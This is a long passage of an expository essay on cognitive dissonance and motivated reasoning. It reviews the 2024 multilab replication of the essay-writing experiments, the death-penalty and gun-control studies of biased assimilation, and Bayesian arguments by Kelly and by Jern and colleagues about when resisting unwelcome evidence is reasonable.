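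Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic, but Bergen used harder exams and a university in Tehran used classes at six in the morning. Students read that a university committee was considering the change and already had enough arguments against it. They had up to five minutes to write three short arguments in favour. In the high-choice group the experimenter first told them that taking part was "completely up to you", asked whether they were willing and gave them a form to sign. In the low-choice group the experimenter just told them to start. A third group, also under high choice, wrote a neutral essay about other matters that a future committee should look into, which did not conflict with their opinion of fees.

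The main analysis of opinions after the essay covered 3,822 students. Vaidis and colleagues had excluded people who had guessed the purpose of the study, were about to leave the university or had been interrupted, as well as one laboratory where too many refused. They kept the remaining students who refused to write or argued for the wrong side. Earlier researchers had usually dropped such people, who tend to be the most stubborn, and this made a change of attitude easier to find. The results were much the same when Vaidis and colleagues dropped them too.

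| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the change afterwards (1–9) | Movement since the first survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay in favour, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Essay in favour, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder about choice made students feel considerably freer to refuse to argue for the change (d = 0.77), but it made no difference to their opinions. The d for high against low choice was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.04, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The upper end of that range corresponds to less than a tenth of a point on the nine-point scale. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out any meaningful effect of the reminder on opinions, at least under these conditions. Results did not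 differ significantly between laboratories.

### What moved the essay writers

Students who argued for the change favoured it more afterwards than students who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that this "tends to support the core hypothesis" of cognitive dissonance theory.

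The shift was small. Students who wrote the neutral essay also became about half a point more favourable between the two surveys, perhaps because most students had started so near the bottom of the scale that their answers had little room to fall. The essay arguing for the change therefore accounts for roughly half a point, and the average student who wrote it still firmly opposed the change.

Because the researchers assigned the essays at random, the task must have caused the difference. It is much harder to tell which part of it was responsible. Students in the first two groups contradicted their own opinion, but they also spent several minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees, which the neutral group did not do. They may also have guessed which answer the experimenter would like. Any of these could have shifted their ratings.

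The students' reported feelings partly fit dissonance theory. Those who argued for the change felt more uncomfortable while writing than the neutral group, and much more conflicted. But if discomfort pushes people to change their minds, the opinion gap between the groups should have shrunk once the analysis accounted for it, and instead the gap grew slightly. Within the high-choice group, the students who reported the most discomfort were the least favourable to the change afterwards.

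A defender of the theory could answer that the questions about feelings came after the question about fees, so students who had already changed their minds may have felt better by then and remembered less unease. The fiercest opponents of higher fees may also have found the essay most unpleasant and changed their opinions least. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the study to test the role of feelings, and they draw no firm conclusion from these figures.

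### The dispute over choice

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who defend the theory, objected in a commentary that the low-choice group had too much choice. Its average choice rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale. If students felt fairly free even when the experimenter simply told them to write, they would have felt dissonance too, and the theory would predict equal opinion change in both groups. Other critics added that people may feel freer in experiments than they used to, because consent forms now stress that participation is voluntary.

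Sleegers and colleagues compared the ratings with those in 61 earlier studies. The low-choice students had felt freer than low-choice groups usually do, but in nine of the studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers who ran those studies had interpreted their results as support for the theory. The objection also assumes that moderate freedom produces as much dissonance as high freedom. If dissonance instead rises steadily with felt freedom, the two groups' opinions should have differed at least a little, because the groups differed by about two points in how free they felt. Some theorists have held that choice works in an all-or-nothing way, but dissonance researchers have never agreed on this.

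Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024, *From the illusion of choice to actual control*) reanalysed the data using how free each student said she felt instead of the group she was in. Among those who had argued for the change, only students who reported high freedom moved towards it. This resembles the classic effect, but the researchers had measured felt freedom, not assigned it. A student who hates the idea of higher fees may feel forced into the task and also keep her opinion afterwards. Felt freedom and a change of mind would then be related even if neither caused the other. Sleegers and colleagues raise this possibility, and point out that the relationship was reversed among the neutral essay writers, which dissonance theory does not explain.

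The Harmon-Joneses also suspected other features of the design, including a short unrelated task before the essay. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people in ordinary life have nearly always just been doing something else, so the effect would rarely occur outside a laboratory if a filler task can abolish it. In a further defence, QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the Harmon-Joneses point out that only one of the two experiments in Croyle and Cooper's article showed the change in attitudes. They think this made it a poor choice for a replication, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the original result.

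The most serious objection is that the low-choice group may not have felt forced, which a study could test by adding a group that does. Until then, the best available evidence is that giving people a choice has no effect on how much writing an essay changes their opinions.

### Other ways an essay could change a mind

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a rival account called self-perception. According to Bem, people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they see themselves do. A student who praises the pegs for one dollar concludes that he must have quite liked them, while a student paid twenty dollars can explain his praise by the money. This account doesn't require any discomfort, but it makes the same prediction as Festinger's, so the two were hard to tell apart.

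Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tried to separate the two explanations in 1974 by giving people a pill that supposedly made them tense, so that they could blame it for their unease. Those people did not shift their attitudes, which suggests that unease normally plays a part, though the experiment had only ten people per group. Vaidis and colleagues also count the discomfort in their own data as evidence against Bem. That seems too quick, because an essay can be unpleasant to write and still change the writer's mind for some other reason. The result on choice is a bigger problem for Bem, because his account also predicts a difference between the high-choice and low-choice groups. An onlooker would learn less about a student's opinions from an essay she had been told to write.

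Claude Steele's theory of self-affirmation attributes the discomfort to a threat to a person's view of herself. A student who has just helped argue for charging her classmates more may feel disloyal. She can recover her self-respect by deciding that higher fees are reasonable, or by thinking about something unrelated that she is proud of, even though this doesn't resolve the inconsistency. Steele and Thomas Liu reported in 1983 that people who had affirmed their values changed their attitudes less. Their groups averaged between six and thirteen people, so the finding needs a larger test, and the 2024 replication did not include a self-affirmation task. Still, a disloyal act should trouble people more if they chose it, so Steele's theory faces the same difficulty as Bem's.

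The simplest explanation for the change in opinion would be that people find their own arguments persuasive. Irving Janis and Bert King showed in the 1950s that people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their minds more than people who heard one or read one aloud. Festinger and Carlsmith recognized that this could explain their 1959 result if the one-dollar students had tried harder to convince the young woman. They had secretly taped the conversations, and two raters who didn't know what each student had been paid scored how much he said and how convincingly he said it. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on every measure, so self-persuasion does not easily explain the result.

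The idea that students are persuaded by their own arguments fits the 2024 result better than its rivals do, since an argument for higher fees is just as good whether or not its author chose to write it. This explanation doesn't predict that students will feel conflicted, but it doesn't rule that out either. Researchers could test it on students who have no opinion about fees. If the arguments are what persuade, writing the essay should change these students' views too, whereas dissonance theory predicts little change because the essay contradicts nothing they believe. Raters also scored how persuasive the 2024 essays were, and researchers could use those scores to check whether students who argued better changed their views more. If they did, skill in argument would sometimes weaken a person's own beliefs, provided something first led them to argue the other side.

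### Acting against a belief and meeting evidence against it

The students in these experiments got no evidence that they were wrong. By Bayes' rule, arguments they came up with only because an experimenter asked should hardly have changed their minds, unless one was a good point they had never considered. Some of the change in opinion in 2024 may therefore have been a mistake, and a student whose opinion didn't change at all was not necessarily being stubborn.

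If the teacher of the evening course asked the woman with the herbal tablets to write a page on why they are useless, the 2024 result suggests that she would probably think slightly less of them afterwards, whether she had volunteered or been required to write it. That gives little indication of how she would treat a sound trial that found the tablets useless. She can discount a page she wrote because she was asked to, but to keep her belief despite the trial she would have to find fault with it, decide that other evidence outweighs it, or ignore it.

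The replication is indirectly relevant to her case because dissonance theorists use the same motive, the need to relieve discomfort, to explain both why students come to agree with an essay they wrote and why believers explain away a refutation. The 2024 students did report conflict, so the feeling seems real. The evidence that it changes minds is weaker than it was, because the method that produced much of it failed on its central prediction and another process can account for the rest. People may still resist unwelcome evidence as strongly as Festinger supposed, but induced-compliance experiments can no longer provide much of the support for the claim that dissonance is the reason.

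## Mixed evidence on capital punishment and gun control

Other psychologists have studied how people treat evidence by giving believers research findings or arguments to read and comparing their reactions to the welcome and unwelcome ones. In the best-known experiment of this kind, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies, and each side reported being more convinced of its position afterward. Later researchers have repeatedly found that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, but have had much less success in showing that the two sides' views move further apart.

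### The same two studies for both sides

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student then read about two made-up studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found that the penalty deterred murder and the other found that it didn't. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

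The students first saw a card with only a study's result and rated how far it had changed their opinions, on a scale from −8 to +8. Next they read about the method, the objections critics had raised and the authors' replies. They rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again reported any change of opinion. Then they did the same for the other study.

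*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints the 1979 ratings and an updated version of the reading material. One study in the updated version compared ten pairs of neighbouring states and found that in eight pairs, the state with the death penalty had more murders. Critics objected that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. The study's researchers replied with a second set, in which the death-penalty state had more murders in seven pairs.

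In the table, positive numbers mean that students found a study convincing or reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty.

| Average answer in 1979 | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | +1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| Reported change after the result alone: deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Reported change after the result alone: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
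| Reported change after the details: deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after the details: no deterrence | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, though opponents of the death penalty were lukewarm even about theirs. When the students had seen only the results, both sides said they had moved a little in the direction of each finding. But after reading the details, supporters said the study against deterrence had left them more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said the study showing deterrence had left them more against it. The details included objections to each study, so the students did not have to find flaws themselves.

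Lord and his colleagues concluded that social science research on such issues would "frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate". That is a large conclusion to draw from 48 students at one university, and it depends on the students having accurately reported how their opinions had changed.

### Time spent on unwelcome arguments

Lord and colleagues suspected that people accept welcome evidence at face value and criticize unwelcome evidence. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, looked for direct evidence of this. They surveyed University of Michigan students on many issues, and four to six weeks later 54 of them returned to read fourteen short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. For example, an argument against the death penalty was that courts might condemn innocent people, and an argument for it was that a person sentenced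 to death would never commit another crime. The students had to judge only how well each conclusion followed from the reason given, whether or not they agreed with it.

On five of the issues, including the death penalty, abortion and hitting children, students rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones and spent longer reading them. The pattern did not appear for executing murderers under sixteen or for random alcohol checks on drivers, the two issues the students had said they knew least about.

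Afterwards the students had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about a conclusion from each issue. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion listed more arguments against it than those who agreed. Some of these arguments made the same point in different words. One student, defending adoption by gay couples, wrote that they could provide as much care as other couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and money.

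In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith gave the argument about condemning innocent people to 85 students at Brown University, all of whom had scored near the average on a test of facts about the death penalty. Students who favoured the death penalty listed 5.2 arguments on average, compared with 3.5 for students who opposed it. Among those in favour, students with strong feelings about the issue produced more counter-arguments than the others, and also repeated themselves more. Since all the students knew roughly the same amount, differences in knowledge are unlikely to explain these results. Repeating an objection adds nothing to the case, but it may make a reader feel that she has answered an argument thoroughly.

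People may read unwelcome arguments more slowly because they have met them less often. Edwards and Smith did not measure familiarity, but they point out that longer reading went with listing more thoughts, which suggests that people were doing more than decoding an unfamiliar sentence. In their account, when an argument conflicts with an existing belief, people search their memory for material against the argument. They leave open whether a wish to protect the belief drives the search. Their results are therefore compatible with Festinger's theory but are not evidence that discomfort is the cause.

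### Political knowledge as ammunition

If people use what they remember to attack arguments, those who remember more should be better at it. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested this idea in two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. They thought the arguments in earlier experiments were too bland to provoke anyone, so they took theirs from interest groups and political parties. The topics were gun control and affirmative action (policies that favour disadvantaged groups in hiring or admissions). They measured political knowledge with 17 questions, such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto, and compared the top third of scorers with the bottom third.

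In one task, students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. Although they were told to be even-handed, the most knowledgeable third chose sources on their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

In another task, students rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. They favoured their own side, but in three of the four comparisons (two topics in each of two experiments) only the most knowledgeable third clearly did so. The exception was gun control in the first experiment, where the least knowledgeable students were just as biased. On average, students spent one or two seconds longer on unwelcome arguments, but knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent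 four to seven seconds longer. In the second experiment, knowledgeable students also listed more thoughts, most of them attacking the arguments they disliked.

Taber and Lodge asked the same six questions before and after each task to see whether opinions grew more extreme. They then calculated a slope relating the differences between students in the first set of answers to those in the second. A slope above 1 means that the differences grew, and a slope below 1 means that they shrank. After the students had rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27 for the most knowledgeable third and 1.20 for the least knowledgeable third. On gun control, it was 1.15 for the most knowledgeable third and 0.76 for the least. The evidence that knowledge increases bias is therefore stronger for how these students handled arguments than for how far their opinions moved.

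Each slope comes from only about forty people. Taber and Lodge could not assign political knowledge at random, and students who know the rules for overriding a veto may also care more about politics. Political knowledge is also not a reasoning skill like numeracy or cognitive reflection. Knowing who sits in Congress gives a person material for an argument, while numeracy also helps her notice when her own side's figures are wrong. Kahan later measured numeracy in an experiment that used a table of crime figures for cities with and without a gun ban.

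### How skill could increase bias

Reasoning skill can increase bias when people scrutinise evidence selectively. By Bayes' rule, the woman with the herbal tablets had even odds after she corrected her old arguments. Suppose she now finds four new trials of equal quality, two in favour of the tablets and two against. Each favourable trial should multiply her odds by 4 and each unfavourable one should divide them by 4, so her odds should stay at 1 to 1.

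Every trial has some weakness, and she discards a trial if she finds one. Let s be the probability that she finds it when she looks, which is a simple measure of her skill. Suppose also that she looks only at the unfavourable trials. The sum is easiest with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by 4 then means adding ln 4. With all four trials included, the total is zero. Discarding an unfavourable trial removes a −ln 4, and she discards 2s of them on average, so

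average shift in log odds = 2s × ln 4

With s = 0.25, the shift is 0.5 × ln 4 = ln 2, so her typical odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. With s = 0.75, the shift is 1.5 × ln 4 = ln 8, so they become 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. These odds are averages on the logarithmic scale. Any single reader discards none, one or both of the unfavourable trials and finishes at 1 to 1, 4 to 1 or 16 to 1.

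| Skill at finding fault | Finish at 1 to 1 | Finish at 4 to 1 | Finish at 16 to 1 | Typical odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.25 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 2 to 1 |
| s = 0.75 | 6% | 38% | 56% | 8 to 1 |

Her mistake was not looking for the same weaknesses in the other two trials. Checking a surprising result more carefully can be reasonable, but here the trials are equally good and she started with no reason to expect either answer.

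If she checks the favourable trials as well, she also discards 2s of those on average, so the average shift is zero at any level of skill. Chance may still leave her with more trials on one side, but the imbalance is as likely to count against the tablets as for them. Let h be the share of unfavourable trials she checks and f the share of favourable ones. The average shift is 2s × (h − f) × ln 4. Skill multiplies any imbalance in her checking, so the amplification claim holds only if she has the skill and applies it unequally.

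The formula is also consistent with the equal-bias claim. Suppose a skilled reader, with s = 0.75, checks every unfavourable trial and two-thirds of the favourable ones. Her average shift is 2 × 0.75 × 1/3 × ln 4, or ln 2, the same as for an unskilled reader who checks only the unfavourable trials. Whether skilled people are more biased therefore depends on whether they also check more evenly, which arithmetic can't settle. The knowledgeable students at Stony Brook did not check more evenly. They had more objections than their classmates and also chose their reading more unequally.

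### Reported change and measured change

In the calculation, a reader who starts undecided becomes confident after reading balanced evidence. Two readers with opposite preferences would move apart, as the Stanford students said they had. Lord and colleagues did not check those reports by comparing the students' opinions before and after, and people may be bad at judging how their opinions have changed. Asked how her opinion has changed after reading a study she thought was poor, a supporter of the death penalty may mark the favourable end of the scale to show that she is still in favour.

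*The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) compared people's own reports of how their opinions had changed with measurements taken before and after. In four studies, people again judged essays on their own side more favourably. They again reported becoming more extreme on capital punishment, but not on affirmative action, and the before-and-after measurements showed no polarization. People who said they had become more extreme did not go on to write especially strong essays, but those who said they had become more moderate wrote relatively weak ones, so the reports had some connection with their later writing.

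Guess and Coppock report that of several other replications of the 1979 experiment, none that measured opinions before and after found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, make the slightly weaker claim that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. They reserve the term for people who start with a moderate view and become extreme. Someone who moves from neutral to a moderate view, they say, has only been "articulating a position".

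Taber and Lodge agree that the 1979 measure was unconvincing, but they think the measures in the replications were poor too. Most researchers had used one question with a fixed range of answers, and a person who has already chosen the highest answer cannot go higher. Taber and Lodge used six questions, which made an increase easier to detect. But everyone in their experiments saw arguments, so they could not tell how opinions would have changed without any. Answering the same questions twice, with some thought about the issue in between, might be enough to make people's views more definite.

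### Experiments with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock make the same objection to the 1979 experiment, in which every student read both studies. They ran three large experiments that randomly assigned people to different information, to look for "backlash", a change of opinion in the opposite direction to the evidence.

The first took place in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw graphs from an invented study linking strict gun laws to less gun violence, some saw graphs linking them to more, and some saw neither. In the second experiment, 1,169 people recruited online watched two videos about the minimum wage. In the third, 686 people read two reports on capital punishment, adapted from the 1979 material, that pointed the same way, pointed opposite ways or were inconclusive. (The numbers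 in the last two experiments include small corrections from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.)

The table shows how unwelcome information affected people on each side. For the minimum wage, the comparison group watched one video from each side.

| Unwelcome information | Who received it | Effect on their opinion | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs against gun control | Supporters of stricter laws | 7 percentage points less support | Yes |
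| Graphs for gun control | Opponents | 2 points more support | No |
| Two videos against a higher minimum wage | Supporters of a rise | Preferred wage $1.70 lower | Yes |
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage | Opponents | Preferred wage $0.60 higher | Borderline |
| Each report against deterrence | Supporters of the death penalty | 0.33 lower on a 7-point scale | Yes |
| Each report for deterrence | Opponents | 0.07 higher on a 7-point scale | No |

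All six effects were in the direction of the evidence, although some were tiny. Opponents of the death penalty hardly changed their view of the penalty itself, but each report that it deterred murder made them noticeably more inclined to believe that it did. Across all measures, 23 of 24 estimates went in the direction of the information, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero. Effects in the second and third experiments were weaker but still visible ten days later.

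Guess and Coppock also looked for backlash among people with extreme opinions, and separately by political party and by whether people called themselves liberal, moderate or conservative. They found a hint of it only among people who said gun control mattered little to them, which is not the group in which the theory would predict it. The hint disappeared once they allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

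A fixed scale could hide some backlash. Opponents of the death penalty who read one report on each side averaged 1.8 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had little room to report more hostility. The minimum-wage experiment avoids this problem because people could name any amount from $0 to $25. Opponents of a rise could have answered the videos by asking for a much lower wage, but on average they asked for a slightly higher one.

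Polarization can occur without backlash. The woman with the tablets ignores unfavourable trials and counts favourable ones in full, so an unfavourable trial alone doesn't raise her confidence, but a mix of both kinds does. To test for this, researchers have to compare people who read mixed evidence with people who read nothing informative.

The second and third experiments allow roughly that comparison. Reading one report on each side, rather than two inconclusive ones, raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among supporters of the death penalty and 0.30 among opponents. Watching one video on each side of the minimum-wage debate, rather than videos about routine legal requirements, raised the preferred wage by 49 cents among supporters of a rise and 60 cents among opponents. In both cases the two sides moved in the same direction by similar amounts. On questions about support for the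 policies, the gap between the two sides widened slightly, but this could easily be due to chance.

One result fits Guess and Coppock's conclusion less well. People who watched one pair of opposing videos ended up with more widely scattered opinions than those who watched the routine ones. Some viewers may have polarized, but Guess and Coppock point out that opinions would also spread if everyone responded in the expected direction and some responded more strongly. The pair was the most extreme of four, and in the capital-punishment experiment mixed reports did not reliably widen the spread.

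### Judging unequally without moving apart

In the third experiment, the people who read one report on each side also followed the exact 1979 procedure, and their ratings were as lopsided as the original ratings. Supporters of the death penalty rated the favourable report 4.1 points more convincing than the unfavourable one, and opponents rated the unfavourable one 2.2 points more convincing. When asked how their opinions had changed, the two sides again reported moving apart, and by more than in 1979. Guess and Coppock accept all of these results and dispute only that they show opinions diverging.

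Selective scrutiny can weaken the effect of an unwelcome study on a person's beliefs without reversing it. Suppose a reader gives even odds to a conclusion she dislikes, then reads a study that should multiply those odds by 4. If her dislike of the study leads her to multiply them by only 1.5, she still ends up at 1.5 to 1 in favour of the conclusion.

But if she gives a study that supports her side its full factor of 4, the two studies together leave her at 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1 in that side's favour, and someone with the opposite preference would end up equally far the other way. So if ratings matched the weight people give to evidence, ratings as unequal as those in 1979 and the replication should produce visible polarization. Researchers who measure opinions directly seldom see it, so the ratings probably overstate how unequally people weigh the studies. Part of a low score for an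 unwelcome study may just reflect annoyance with its conclusion.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) extends the argument to experiments on many other policies and concludes that opposing groups generally respond to information in the same direction and by about the same small amount. These are average responses, so a minority could respond differently. If nine people in ten moved 0.2 points towards the evidence and the tenth moved 0.5 points away, the average shift would still be 0.13 points towards it.

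Skilled reasoners might be that minority. Guess and Coppock did not measure political knowledge or reasoning skill, so their experiments cannot show whether the most able people resisted more. Their results do make it unlikely that most people harden their views when they meet unwelcome evidence. Taber and Lodge's students remain a possible exception, but the evidence comes from small groups at one university and relies on a test of their political knowledge.

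## When holding on to a belief is reasonable

Sometimes a careful person should rate an unwelcome study lower than a welcome one of the same quality, as people did in the mixed-evidence experiments. For example, anyone who reads that a man has run a mile in two minutes should suspect that the stopwatch was wrong. Some philosophers and psychologists go further and argue that two reasonable people can read the same evidence and then disagree more than they did before.

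### Doubting a study because of its result

Studies are sometimes wrong, through error, fraud or bad luck. A faulty study is more likely than a sound one to report something false, so a reader who has good grounds for thinking a result false also has reason to suspect the study. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this in 1979 when they discussed their own students. They gave virgin births and herbal cures for cancer as examples of reports that people are right to doubt.

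Suppose that the sister of the woman with the herbal tablets, the nurse, is 90 per cent sure that they prevent colds, while a colleague on her ward puts the chance at 10 per cent. Both read a trial that found no benefit. Before seeing the result, both thought the trial 80 per cent likely to be sound. They also agree that a sound trial gets the right answer nine times in ten and that an unsound one is no better than tossing a coin. Then

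probability of "no benefit" if the tablets work = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

probability of "no benefit" if they don't = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The likelihood ratio is 0.18/0.82, or 0.22. The sister's odds fall from 9:1 to about 2:1, which leaves her 66 per cent sure of the tablets. Her colleague's confidence falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

They should also change their minds about the trial. For the sister, the probability of this result was 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.244. Cases in which the trial is sound make up 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.144 of that, so she should now put the probability that the trial is sound at 0.144/0.244, or 59 per cent. The same calculation raises her colleague's figure to 87 per cent. If a psychologist asked the two nurses to rate the trial, they would give very different answers without either having made a mistake.

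But the trial made both of them less sure that the tablets work, and an equally good trial that found a benefit would return them to exactly 90 and 10 per cent. This argument justifies unequal ratings but not polarization. Guess and Coppock found roughly this pattern: people rated the reports very unequally, but their beliefs moved in the same direction.

The sister can still count her doubts about the trial twice. The ratio of 0.22 already allows for the chance that the trial is unsound. If she weakens it again to match her new figure of 59 per cent, she is using her belief in the tablets to protect that same belief, and she ends up 76 per cent sure of them instead of 66.

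The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Thomas Kelly who studied the archives on the flood prophecy) objects to this kind of extra discount in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). Suppose an undecided person consults two equally reliable experts who disagree, and each expert's word should change her odds by a factor of 4. If she lets an expert who contradicts her current opinion count for only 2, she finishes at 2 to 1 in favour of whichever expert she saw first, perhaps only because that expert's office was closer to her home. Kelly thinks the order in which a person receives evidence should not affect what she ought to believe. The nurses' calculation meets this requirement, because multiplying by the two likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order.

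### What a harder look turns up

Kelly contrasts two ways of resisting an argument. A dogmatist reasons that since her belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and that she may ignore misleading evidence. The flaw in this reasoning, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman identified, is that the new evidence may leave her with too little reason to hold the belief, and then she has no grounds for calling the evidence misleading. The students in the mixed-evidence experiments were not dogmatists of this kind, since people tend to give unwelcome evidence more attention, not less. Kelly's defence of them has five steps:

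1. People look harder at evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, so they find more of its real flaws and think of more alternative explanations for it.
2. A real flaw is a good reason to discount a study, whatever made the reader look for it.
3. How strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows about.
4. The flaws and rival explanations she has found are therefore part of her evidence.
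5. Two people who read the same studies can end up with different evidence, and each is reasonable to follow her own.

For the second step, Kelly imagines Cebes, a companion of Socrates, hearing an argument that the soul is immortal, which he doesn't believe. If Cebes rejects the argument just because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him examine it closely until he notices that a word changes meaning halfway through, his objection is as good as it would be from someone who wanted the argument to succeed.

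The third step concerns explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A person who believes in deterrence already has an explanation and tends to stop there, while a doubter looks for another and may find a good one. Kelly's historical example is the belief that God designed living things to suit their surroundings. He argues that this belief lost some support as soon as Darwin offered a rival explanation, even before anyone had shown that the rival was better. The woman with the tablets also found a rival explanation when she realised that her healthy winters began the year her youngest child left nursery.

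Kelly adds that scientists do this too. They spend far more effort on results their accepted theory can't explain than on looking for new explanations of results it can explain, and few people would call them unreasonable.

The defence works only if the flaws are real and the rival explanations are plausible. It can explain only part of the gap in the 1979 ratings, because the researchers supplied objections to both studies.

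### Studies that nobody checked

Kelly limits the defence to people who don't know that they check evidence unevenly. Suppose a woman hears about a man named Leopold only from a friend, who passes on only what makes him look bad. If she has no reason to suspect this, she can reasonably dislike Leopold, but once she finds out, she should think better of him. Likewise, a person who knows that she scrutinizes mainly the evidence that contradicts her beliefs should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from this.

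Suppose the woman gives her tablets even odds of working and has read two trials for them and two against. Half of all such trials have a flaw that makes their results worthless. She checks only the unfavourable trials for flaws, and when there is one she finds it three times in four. A trial that has passed her check is 80 per cent likely to be sound, so it should change her odds by a factor of 0.82/0.18, or 4.6, like the trial the nurses read. An unchecked trial is only 50 per cent likely to be sound, so it should change them by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3.

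| Flaws found in the two unfavourable trials | How often this happens | Her confidence if she counts unchecked trials as sound as checked ones | Her confidence if she discounts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both | 23% | 95% | 84% |
| In one | 43% | 82% | 54% |
| In neither | 34% | 50% | 21% |
| Average | | 74% | 50% |

One-sided checking raises her confidence on average only if she forgets that she hasn't checked the favourable trials. If she remembers, finding no flaws in an unfavourable trial is strong evidence against the tablets, and she should give it more weight the better she is at finding flaws. If she caught only one flaw in four, a trial that passed her check would have a factor of 2.7 instead of 4.6. Skilled readers therefore have a stronger reason than others to change their minds when they find no flaws in a study that contradicts their beliefs.

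### People who start from different assumptions

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that polarization can occur even when nobody overlooks anything. In one of their examples, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white.

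In their models, two people agree on how likely each result would be in every possible situation. They differ only in how likely they think each situation is. If the result depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, both people must revise their belief in it in the same direction, as the two nurses did. They can revise it in opposite directions if the result also depends on something else they disagree about.

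One model applies this to the capital-punishment experiment. Alice is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that most experts agree with her. Bob thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it deters murder and an 80 per cent chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that when the experts are right, nine studies in ten give the correct answer, and that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes either answer equally likely. They then read one study on each side. The chance of that pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong.

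| Does it deter? | What most experts think | Chance of the two results | Alice before | Alice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It deters | 0.09 | 16% | 7.2% |
| Yes | It doesn't | 0.25 | 64% | 80.5% |
| No | It deters | 0.25 | 4% | 5.0% |
| No | It doesn't | 0.09 | 16% | 7.2% |

Conflicting studies suggest that the experts are wrong. Alice believes that most experts deny deterrence, so her confidence in deterrence rises from 80 to 88 per cent. Bob believes that most experts accept it, so his confidence falls from 20 to 12 per cent. Jern and colleagues tried thousands of randomly chosen probabilities in networks of this type. Between 5 and 12 per cent of the trials produced such a divergence, so it doesn't require unusual probabilities.

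Jern and colleagues say only that their explanation is possible. It requires both supporters and opponents to think that the experts disagree with them, and nobody asked the 1979 students what they thought the experts believed. The explanation also accounts for a divergence that the students reported but that later researchers, who measured opinions directly, have seldom found.

To better control people's assumptions, Jern and colleagues gave 417 people recruited online a puzzle about invented diseases. A chart showed how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes. Participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result indicated the most common disease and the other a rare disease in the opposite class. The result indicating the rare disease was probably wrong, so by Bayes' rule participants should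 have become more confident in their original diagnosis. After a reminder that the tests couldn't both be right, 43 per cent of people in this condition became more certain, compared with 22 per cent of a control group whose results each indicated only a class. Without the reminder, people in this condition were still more likely than the control group to become more certain, but most often they became less certain.

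Many participants didn't follow Bayes' rule. But the disease was imaginary, so they had no pride at stake, and some still grew more confident after seeing contradictory evidence. This happened more often when they had good reason to become more confident. Polarization alone is therefore weak evidence that people are defending something.

### Polarization that people can see coming

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no view on whether some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Most Oxford students thought so and most Harvard students didn't, so he could predict how his choice would affect his opinion.

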